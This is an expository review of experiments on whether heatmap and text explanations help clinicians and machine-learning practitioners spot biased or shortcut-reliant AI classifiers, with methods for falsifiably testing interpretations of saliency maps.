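Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine vignettes, which gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

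The first two vignettes came without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating of how likely each disease was, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI vignettes, the model was reasonably accurate, while the other three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw heatmaps of what the models had used.

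The researchers presented one biased model as a pneumonia detector, but it estimated the patient's age and rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. In an example the University of Michigan published, the heatmap coloured the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication for hospital doctors, that the researchers meant such faults to be obvious. They expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the model.

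| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians' accuracy fell from about 73% to about 62% when they saw the biased models' predictions without heatmaps, and to about 64% when they saw them with heatmaps. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinician correctly judges not to have it. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses because the AI had suggested them.

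The researchers estimated the benefit of the heatmaps at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have done slight harm or prevented almost two-thirds of the damage. The University of Michigan's summary, that clinicians can't catch bad advice even with an explanation, overstates this evidence. But the maps clearly did not solve the problem, because clinicians who saw them still did at least 4.9 points worse than the baseline.

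The result doesn't show why the clinicians went wrong. Some may have looked at the rating but not the heatmap. Others may have misread the map, because ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray and colour on the bones could look like an imprecise mark on the tissue behind them. A clinician who recognised fragile bones might have decided that the model was sensibly allowing for frailty, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Others may have thought the map was broken and trusted the rating anyway, as some of the people guessing ages did.

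A more prominent display might help clinicians who overlook the map, and training might help those who misread it. Neither would help much if a clinician reads the map correctly but finds a plausible way to justify what it shows by appealing to frailty. She would need to see the model fail on an old patient with healthy lungs.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians overlook explanations. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe (cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). But a physician who hasn't realised that the advice is unsafe has no reason to look harder. About two-thirds of Jabbour's participants did not know that AI models could be systematically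 biased by patients' characteristics, so many of them can't have been looking for this kind of fault. Others may have looked carefully and still not changed their minds, which is what Yang and colleagues' formula implies will happen when a heatmap is unlike any the reader expects.

The study took place online, with no real patients at risk, and its participants were not imaging specialists. Radiologists might have been quicker to object to a pneumonia model that marked the spine.

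### Mistakes on brain scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or lower-grade. The surgeons graded each scan three times, first on their own, then after seeing the model's answer, and finally after seeing a heatmap. This showed how their judgements changed with each piece of information, whereas Jabbour's clinicians judged each disease once, after seeing everything.

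The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many slightly noisy copies of a scan. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected this model's decisions most faithfully. Clinicians averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the model by itself scored 88.0%.

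Unlike these averages, the paper's counts of individual decisions show whether the heatmaps helped surgeons catch the model's mistakes. The table covers the 759 cases in which a surgeon gave all three answers.

| Surgeon's correct answers | When the model was wrong (89 cases) | When the model was right (670 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 (56%) | 576 (86%) |
| After seeing the model's answer | 42 (47%) | 612 (91%) |
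| After seeing the heatmap | 43 (48%) | 616 (92%) |

When the model was wrong, seeing its answer led surgeons to abandon eight correct judgements. The heatmap then led them to correct three mistakes they shared with the model, but also to replace two more correct answers with the model's wrong ones, for a net gain of one case in 89.

Ud Din and colleagues stress that 31% of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong, which is four of 13. After seeing only the model's answer, surgeons made 44 changes, of which eight (18%) were wrong. These numbers are so small that the underlying rates could easily be the same. More importantly, the heatmaps changed only 13 of 759 answers. Jin and colleagues point out that the order of the steps may have contributed to this, because surgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the map.

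Before each explanation map appeared, the researchers also asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Surgeons were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model. A surgeon who had made the same mistake as the model would therefore rarely have asked for the map that might have revealed the mistake.

One surgeon looking at a fairly faithful heatmap wondered if a coloured region marked the dead tissue at the centre of a tumour, then noticed that the temporal lobe contained more dead tissue but had no colour. "I don't know, it's just confusing", the surgeon concluded. A less careful reader might have stopped at the first idea, which was medically sensible, and felt that she understood the model.

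This model made occasional mistakes, as any classifier does, but the researchers had not planted a fault in it. The experiment therefore tests whether heatmaps reveal single errors. It can't show whether surgeons would eventually have noticed a shortcut that the model used in every case.

### Text, heatmaps or both

Heatmaps were more helpful for spotting wrong advice in an experiment that compared them with written explanations. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia", which was right 70% of the time. Of these, 20 came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same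 classifier made all the suggestions.

A language component trained on real radiology reports wrote the text to explain whatever label the classifier gave it. If the classifier suggested pneumonia in a healthy patient, the text would therefore describe signs of pneumonia.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically true, which Kayser and colleagues call "explanation correctness". This differs from faithfulness because an explanation may correctly describe fluid at the base of a lung even though the classifier never used that finding.

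Across all the X-rays, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. If the AI was wrong but the text was largely true, participants agreed with the AI about 10% more often than when they had no explanation. A doctor who confirms that the X-ray contains the shadow described in the text may mistakenly feel that she has also checked the diagnosis.

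Participants nevertheless liked text explanations best. On average they ranked heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation, and judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text. Some of that low opinion may have protected them from wrong suggestions, because a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest gives a doctor a reason to reject what the model suggests.

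The same reaction did harm when the suggestion was right. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, as when a good suggestion came with a poor map or a bad suggestion with a convincing one. When the two matched, people who saw both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. The heatmaps evidently influenced these participants' decisions, and whether that helped depended on whether a bad map was a sign of bad advice.

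Jabbour's clinicians seem to have responded much less to their heatmaps than Kayser's participants did, and differences in experimental design may explain why. After every X-ray, Kayser and colleagues asked how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make participants engage with it. They also doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers. Their participants saw good and bad maps mixed together, which makes a bad one easier to recognise. Nourani's students, who did rate a classifier lower, had also rated every explanation. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so it is not known which matters most.

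### What the other clinical studies measured

Most research on explanations for clinicians does not test whether they catch a faulty model. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found that explanations did, two found a negative effect, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

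In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted the AI's predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The two positive results came from experiments by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who changed what clinicians saw. In one, clinicians read arguments for and against a diagnosis, similar to the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested on students. In the other, they saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap. These experiments had only 10 and 16 participants.

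A larger experiment did not meet the review's criteria because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions while reading mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. Radiologists specialise in imaging, so this result makes it less likely that Jabbour's clinicians failed only because they lacked expertise.

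A review by Ud Din and colleagues concludes that explanations based on examples or concepts look more promising than heatmaps. This is plausible because a clinician who compares cases has to think about alternatives. But the review's strongest evidence for examples is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, and it found better understanding, trust and satisfaction, not better detection of errors. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and most of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians.

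Explanations can help specialists make better diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% balanced accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These averages don't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong predictions or more willing to accept right ones, as the neurosurgeons had after seeing the model's answers.

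### Students and the husky in the snow

The best-known evidence that explanations expose shortcuts comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" from snow or a light background.

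Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students reported whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the snow, and answered again.

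| Students, out of 27 | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 | 25 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, so the explanations apparently did more than confirm existing suspicions. The students who had mentioned snow earlier had also suggested other features, and the explanations made them more certain. Colin and colleagues later found something similar with laypeople and Grad-CAM maps.

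But Ribeiro and colleagues had made the shortcut easy to discover. Two of the classifier's ten answers were visibly wrong, and both errors were consistent with it relying on snow. The students knew about shortcuts from their courses, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked. Jabbour's clinicians worked under less favourable conditions. Ribeiro's study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have thought of the snow on the second attempt anyway.

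### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people a task closer to a developer's job, which was to act as quality testers and decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Some classifiers were sound, and others had faults such as wrong labels in the training data or a dependence on the background. Computer comparisons showed that several kinds of heatmap could reveal the dependence on the background, but people failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right. Checking labels is sensible, but it misses any shortcut that still gives the right answer on the images being checked.

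The researchers in those computer comparisons knew which shortcut to look for, but a developer who inherits a model usually doesn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

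They added a shortcut (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they tagged every image of a child below the age of puberty. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to new images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had the shortcut in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the shortcuts.

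An ideal heatmap of a model that uses the tag would mark only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely real heatmaps resembled this ideal, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. The table gives the scores for images that contained the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses the tag | Hand X-rays: normal model | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: normal model |
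|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to mark it when the model ignored it. For the dog classifier, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more when the model was normal. Colour on the tag would have led a developer to suspect both models, and the map alone would hardly have helped her tell which one was faulty. The heatmaps may have marked the tag in both cases partly because it has sharp edges.

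If she looked only at images without the tag, no heatmap could mark it. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps of such images did look rather different from a normal model's. But she could see this only if she had a normal model for comparison, and even then the difference would not show her that a tag was the cause. Blurred backgrounds were even harder to detect. None of the methods revealed them reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

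The paper also includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions, and the rest also saw one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts (the method that can test for stripes), or the training images that most influenced the output.

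| Median rating | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut, and that only concept scores worked for people who did. This is right by their standard, a clear rejection of the faulty model. But uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions, and the paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. They still gave the normal model a median rating of 4. These explanations seem to have made people doubt the faulty model, but not enough to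 reject it.

Telling people about shortcuts also helped less than one might expect. It lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 for concept scores and did not change it for the other two explanations. Concept scores have an advantage here because they name the feature. A participant who knows that tags can be a problem and sees a high score for "tag" has almost nothing left to interpret. But somebody must think of the tag beforehand to test for it.

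### Data scientists with tools they know

People who have experience with explanation tools can still rationalise the tools' output. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can show exactly how each one affects the prediction. The researchers had planted common faults in a dataset about people's incomes. For instance, they had replaced some high earners' ages with the average age, 38, as an analyst might do with missing values.

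This made the age of 38 appear to raise a person's income sharply. A data scientist ought to be suspicious of such a jump at a single age. One participant noticed it and did not know the reason, but decided that it made sense because it was so clear in the display. The participant had read the display correctly, since the model had learned to predict higher incomes at 38, but did not consider that the data might be wrong. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools, and that few of them could accurately describe what the charts represented.

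Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience to compare two classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses, so in effect it detected the wrong vehicles. After studying 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions, mostly about which classifier was more likely to be right on a new photograph.

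Some participants saw no heatmaps, while others saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or "oracle" maps that the researchers designed to reveal the answer through simple highlighting patterns. Half of the groups with maps saw them only while studying, and the other half also saw them while answering.

| Maps | Correct answers, maps only while studying | Correct answers, maps throughout |
|---|---|---|
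| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heatmaps answered 67.8% correctly. No group differed significantly from them after correction for the number of comparisons, though the group that scored 48.9% came close (p = 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0083). The percentages suggest groups of only about six people, so the experiment could have missed large effects in either direction and does not show that heatmaps are useless for choosing between models.

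The faulty classifier's main weakness was false alarms on cars and other vehicles. When participants described the classifier, 16.7% of those without maps mentioned this weakness, compared with 12.5% of those with real maps and 41.7% of those with oracle maps. Even with oracle maps, whose highlighting was designed to reveal the fault, more than half of the participants did not mention it.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's answer. If the classifier had found no train or bus in the photograph, blurring did not change its answer. Five in six people without maps mentioned this simple pattern, compared with one in eight of those with real maps. Some of those with Grad-CAM maps instead offered theories, such as that the classifier had trouble with vehicles angled more than 45 degrees, or that it "looks for streaks of similar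 colour that form a pattern". With maps to interpret, they seem to have paid less attention to the record of what the classifier did.

### How suspicion could change what people see

These results suggest that explanations expose a shortcut more readily when the reader already suspects it, though researchers have yet to test this directly. Suspicion could help a developer choose which inputs to examine, since a heatmap can reveal a reliance on hospital tags only if the image contains a tag. It may also affect how much a strange explanation should change a person's mind.

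Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heatmap is three times as likely to highlight the bones when a pneumonia model relies on age as when the model is sound and the heatmap is merely imprecise. A clinician who thinks there is a 2% chance that the model relies on age should raise that to about 6% when she sees the bones highlighted. A colleague who has heard that the model may have this fault, and thinks it 30% likely, should raise his estimate to 56%. Although both understood the heatmap, she could reasonably keep using the model, while he has good reason to stop and check.

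The pattern fits the clinicians who had never heard of biased models and the data scientist who accepted the jump at age 38, but other results fit it less well. Many of Ribeiro's students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, and in the only study here that varied the warning, the warning changed the median rating of the faulty model for just one kind of explanation. People may need no warning to notice an obvious shortcut when the model's mistakes point to it. Knowledge of anatomy may not make a warning unnecessary for doctors. Han's doctors readily marked down classifiers that used the wrong region, but they were judging the classifiers, whereas Jabbour's were diagnosing patients and had no instruction to look for a fault.

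A proper test must include sound models as well as faulty ones, because a warning can make people distrust both. In the 2022 experiment, participants who saw only predictions gave the normal model a median rating of 4 if they knew nothing about shortcuts and 3 if the researchers had warned them. People who reject every model after a warning will catch all the faulty ones without learning anything from the explanations.

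## How to test an interpretation instead of rationalising it

To find out whether an interpretation of an explanation is wrong, rather than merely doubt it, a reader has to state it precisely enough that some result would contradict it, and then look for that result. Philosophers of science call such a claim falsifiable. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed papers on programs that learn to play video games and found that researchers who publish heatmaps seldom test their claims this way.

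### Stories about game-playing programs

Such a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which moves earn points. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in all. Every claim took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the behaviour. For example, one paper on a racing game inferred that the agent recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race.

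Just three of the 46 claims came with further evidence. The evidence for one was only more saliency maps, from other runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers changed the picture on the screen, for instance by adding an object, and checked how the agent responded.

Some interpretations are almost impossible to refute. According to one paper, the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what experiment could refute the claim that the agent misunderstood. If the agent had left the diver alone, a reader could just as easily have concluded that it recognised the diver.

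### Turning a heatmap into an experiment

Their remedy starts with writing the claim in a fixed form:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

X is what the map highlights, R is what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and B is what it does as a result. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap, or tunnel, through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often highlight these tunnels. The popular explanation is that the bricks (X) are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel (R), and that it therefore steers the ball towards the tunnel (B).

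The researcher next works out what should happen if the interpretation is true. A tunnel slightly further to the left is still a tunnel, so the map should highlight it about as strongly. The researcher then moves the tunnel and compares the average highlighting in a box around it before and after the move.

Atrey and colleagues made such changes with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Moving an object produces a normal picture, whereas some saliency methods cover or blur pixels and produce pictures that the game would never show. The change must also leave the concept under test intact and disturb as little else as possible. Teleporting the player, for example, alters so many things that the result would be hard to interpret.

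"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tested three interpretations of saliency maps. In Breakout, shifting the wall left weakened the highlighting on the tunnel, and shifting it right strengthened it. The paddle had been on the right, but moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting evidently depended on where the tunnel was. This counts against the usual reading of the map more than against the claim that the agent aims at the tunnel, because the experiment measured the highlighting after each change and not where the agent sent the ball.

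In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as often as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the agent's rewards over time, typically because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the highlighting hardly changed. Its correlation with the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the maps were almost useless for predicting which changes would ruin the agent's play.

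The last interpretation was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, because the highlighting on enemies seemed to increase as they approached. Atrey and colleagues found little evidence for this over 1,000 frames of play. For one of the five enemies, highlighting rose slightly as the distance shrank (a correlation of −0.275). When they moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was close to zero (−0.028).

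None of the three stories was correct as stated. The experiments show that a person can watch many episodes of a game and still see a pattern that isn't there. They don't show how often such stories are wrong, because the researchers chose stories that looked atypical, interesting or popular, and tested them on one kind of agent in two games.

A claim may also be falsifiable but too weak to be worth testing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to strengthen the claim that networks depend on single units that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. "These units are the foundation of the network" is unfalsifiable because "foundation" is undefined. "We should find such units" is falsifiable, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. "Switching them off should lower accuracy" is better. The strongest version predicts that accuracy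 will fall most on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the units are, and includes a rival theory that predicts something else. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks for predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and argues that current causal methods still fall short.

### Testing what a pattern means

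Atrey's procedure changes one input at a time. Another approach compares many inputs, to check whether a pattern of attribution means what the reader takes it to mean. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, give the example of an animal classifier that labels a photograph "dog". Its heatmap appears to highlight the tail. To test this reading, they would ask two questions:

- Does every image that produces a similar explanation also have the tail highlighted?
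- Does every image with a tail produce a similar explanation?

If both answers are yes, the explanation has a semantic match with the idea of a tail. The test can include other labels, since a classifier might also use tails to recognise panthers. A reader who looks only at dogs with highlighted tails won't learn what else produces the same map.

Cinà and others turned this sketch into measurements in a companion paper, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023). Its hypotheses have the form "if A, then B". Suppose a model sorts pictures of roads into safe and dangerous, and someone believes it relies on zebra crossings when a pedestrian is present. A is then "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B might be "at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the crossing". The simplest measure is the share of images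 satisfying A that also satisfy B. Another is the median distance between explanations. If 40% of the attribution falls on the crossing in one image and 10% in another, the distance between them is 0.3. A small median means that the model's explanations are consistent.

The researchers tried this on two language models that answered questions about short passages. They had trained one only on passages where the answer was in the first sentence, so they knew it was biased. The first sentence consistently received about half of the total attribution in the biased model but only about 10% for most passages in the unbiased one, so the attributions distinguished the two models.

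A result on images is harder to interpret. A network classified a red shape as big or small compared with the shapes around it, and was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depended only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest, yet these three together usually received less than half of the attribution. The paper treats this as proof that the model relied on spurious correlations. But a network can't find the largest shape without comparing it with the others, so they should receive some attribution. The attributions may also have been wrong, and the paper concedes that the method gives no reliable information unless explanations are reasonably faithful.

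One of its scores is also less informative than it looks. It measures how well an explanation's closeness to a reference example predicts whether the hypothesis holds. In the image experiments, both the closeness and the hypothesis depend on the share of attribution on the object, so a high score is partly a result of how the test is defined. The hypotheses that the red shape received at least 10% of the attribution and that it received less than 5% both scored highly. A better test of "only when" would have people mark where the feature is present without looking at the attributions.

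### Testing "the model looks at the lung opacity"

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.88, and the heatmap highlights an opacity (a cloudy patch) in the left lung. The doctor concludes that the model "looks at" the opacity. This is too vague to test, since the heatmap already shows that the area mattered in some way. In Atrey's form, the doctor's claim might be that the opacity is salient because the model has learned to detect opacities, and that detecting one raises the pneumonia score.

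If the model relies on the opacity, replacing it with healthy-looking lung should lower the score, and adding one to a healthy X-ray should raise it. To check that the editing itself isn't causing these changes, the same-sized edit can be made to a healthy patch, where it should change the score very little. The scores below are invented.

| X-ray | Scores that support the claim | Scores that refute it |
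|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Opacity replaced with healthy lung | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Healthy patch of the same size replaced | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Healthy X-ray | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Healthy X-ray with an opacity added | 0.79 | 0.12 |

The last row matters because a model may have more than one sufficient reason for the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. If the X-ray also showed fluid around the lung, the score might stay high after the opacity was removed, even though the model used both. Adding an opacity to a healthy X-ray avoids this problem because there are no other signs of disease to keep the score high. If neither test changes the score across many X-rays, the doctor should drop her claim.

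Even the supporting scores don't show whether the model responds to the opacity's density, texture or shape. To find out, she would need edits that change one of these and leave the others alone. Hospitals have no equivalent of ToyBox, so someone has to edit the images convincingly, and a clumsy edit might remove the edge of a rib along with the opacity.

For the semantic-match test, she needs a large set of X-rays in which radiologists have marked every opacity without seeing the heatmaps. She also has to define the pattern in advance, for example as "at least half of the attribution falls on one compact patch of lung". In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 X-rays contain an opacity, and 180 of those (90%) show the pattern on the opacity. A doctor who had seen only these cases would be confident in her reading. But if 320 of the 800 X-rays without an opacity also show the pattern, only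 180 of the 500 X-rays that show it (36%) have an opacity under the patch. This refutes her reading, because the pattern also appears often when there is no opacity.

She needs both tests because either can fail while the other passes. A heatmap method that coloured cloudy patches in any X-ray, whatever the model did, would pass the semantic-match test, and only the edited images would reveal the problem. A model might also respond to opacities as she believes, while its heatmaps highlight areas for so many other reasons that she can't learn this from any one of them.

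### Safeguards for the reader

People can still rationalise when they run these tests if they decide which results count after seeing them. After many published findings in psychology failed to replicate, psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests doing the same in research on explanations. Similarly, before opening a heatmap, a doctor could mark where the colour should fall and where it would change her mind.

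It is not known whether recording an answer before seeing an explanation would reduce rationalisation. The neurosurgeons in Jin's experiment and the participants in Spillner and colleagues' study did answer first, but the researchers used these answers to measure changes of mind. They did not compare people who had committed to an answer with people who hadn't. Spillner and colleagues point out that recording a first choice also forces people to make one, which they may then defend.

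Random controls have a much longer record. The dead salmon of the title was a real fish that neuroscientists put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper proposes a test for the equivalent mistake with neural networks, which extends the randomisation tests for heatmaps to other kinds of explanation. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and again on copies with random weights, then calculates

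p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The random networks need no training, so the test takes little compute even for large models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 15 papers that compare explanations with random or naive ones, and describes the practice as common for feature attributions and concept-based explanations.

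A control has to be hard to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for recognisable physical quantities inside networks that solve equations from physics. One simple control is to shuffle each quantity's values across the grid of points and check that the match gets worse. Every quantity passed that test easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any such network's activity has. For a harder control, the paper compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. Similarly, blobs scattered over an X-ray are too easy a control for a heatmap, because almost any method that follows the body's outlines will look better. A map from an untrained network, or from a model trained for another disease, would be a fairer comparison.

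Experiments with people have used random or uninformative maps too, as Chu's did with faces and Colin's with huskies. Without a group that sees such maps, a researcher can't tell whether people learned from the map or just liked having one.

Researchers have also repeatedly tested whether people can predict a model's output, and the results are less encouraging than satisfaction ratings. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes that a user study can refute a claim such as "a person can predict this model on new inputs", but cannot usefully refute "users found the map helpful". Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 study in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures, and a 2020 study in which the maps helped only weakly with new images. Later experiments found large gains for some tasks and none for others.

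The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends testing decision-support tools by comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. The test would measure how often people detect errors and how often they rightly accept or reject the advice, as well as their opinions. Jabbour's study of the pneumonia model that detected age used much of this design, but most of the clinical research does not.

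Finally, a reader can judge maps without knowing which model produced them. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers looking through pictures can find what they expected to see, as in a Rorschach test. Suppose a doctor sees 20 pairs of heatmaps, each with one from a trained pneumonia classifier and one from an untrained copy, in random order. In each pair, she picks the map she thinks came from the trained classifier. By guessing, she would get about ten right, and she would get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If she scores 11, her sense that a particular map "makes sense" is very weak evidence that it reflects what the classifier learned.

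Some experiments have hidden the source of an explanation for other reasons. Pafla's participants, for example, believed that highlights made by people came from an AI. The study had no group that knew people had made the highlights, so it can't show how much difference hiding the source made.

### Whether to require explanations at all

Researchers who agree that people misread heatmaps still disagree about what hospitals, courts and regulators should do. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against making explanations a condition of using a medical model, and would have hospitals rely on validation. *"Just" accuracy?* summarises perhaps the best argument for this view, which comes from the philosopher Alex London. He argues that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and nobody thinks the worse of them or the treatment as long as there is solid evidence that it does. Babic and colleagues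 add that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes, so requiring explanations now would mean requiring post hoc ones.

In a 2025 appraisal that answers seven criticisms of explainable AI in medicine, Cinà and colleagues argue that nobody has to choose between validation and explanation. They reject the comparison with drugs because medicine also uses machines, such as X-ray equipment, that can fail in ways an operator has to control. Only people who know something about how these machines work may operate them. Clinical trials are also slow and often exclude the kinds of patient that doctors see in practice. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, its developers can discard it before a trial begins. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps decide who gets scarce medical resources,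 because an accuracy figure gives a patient nothing to contest.

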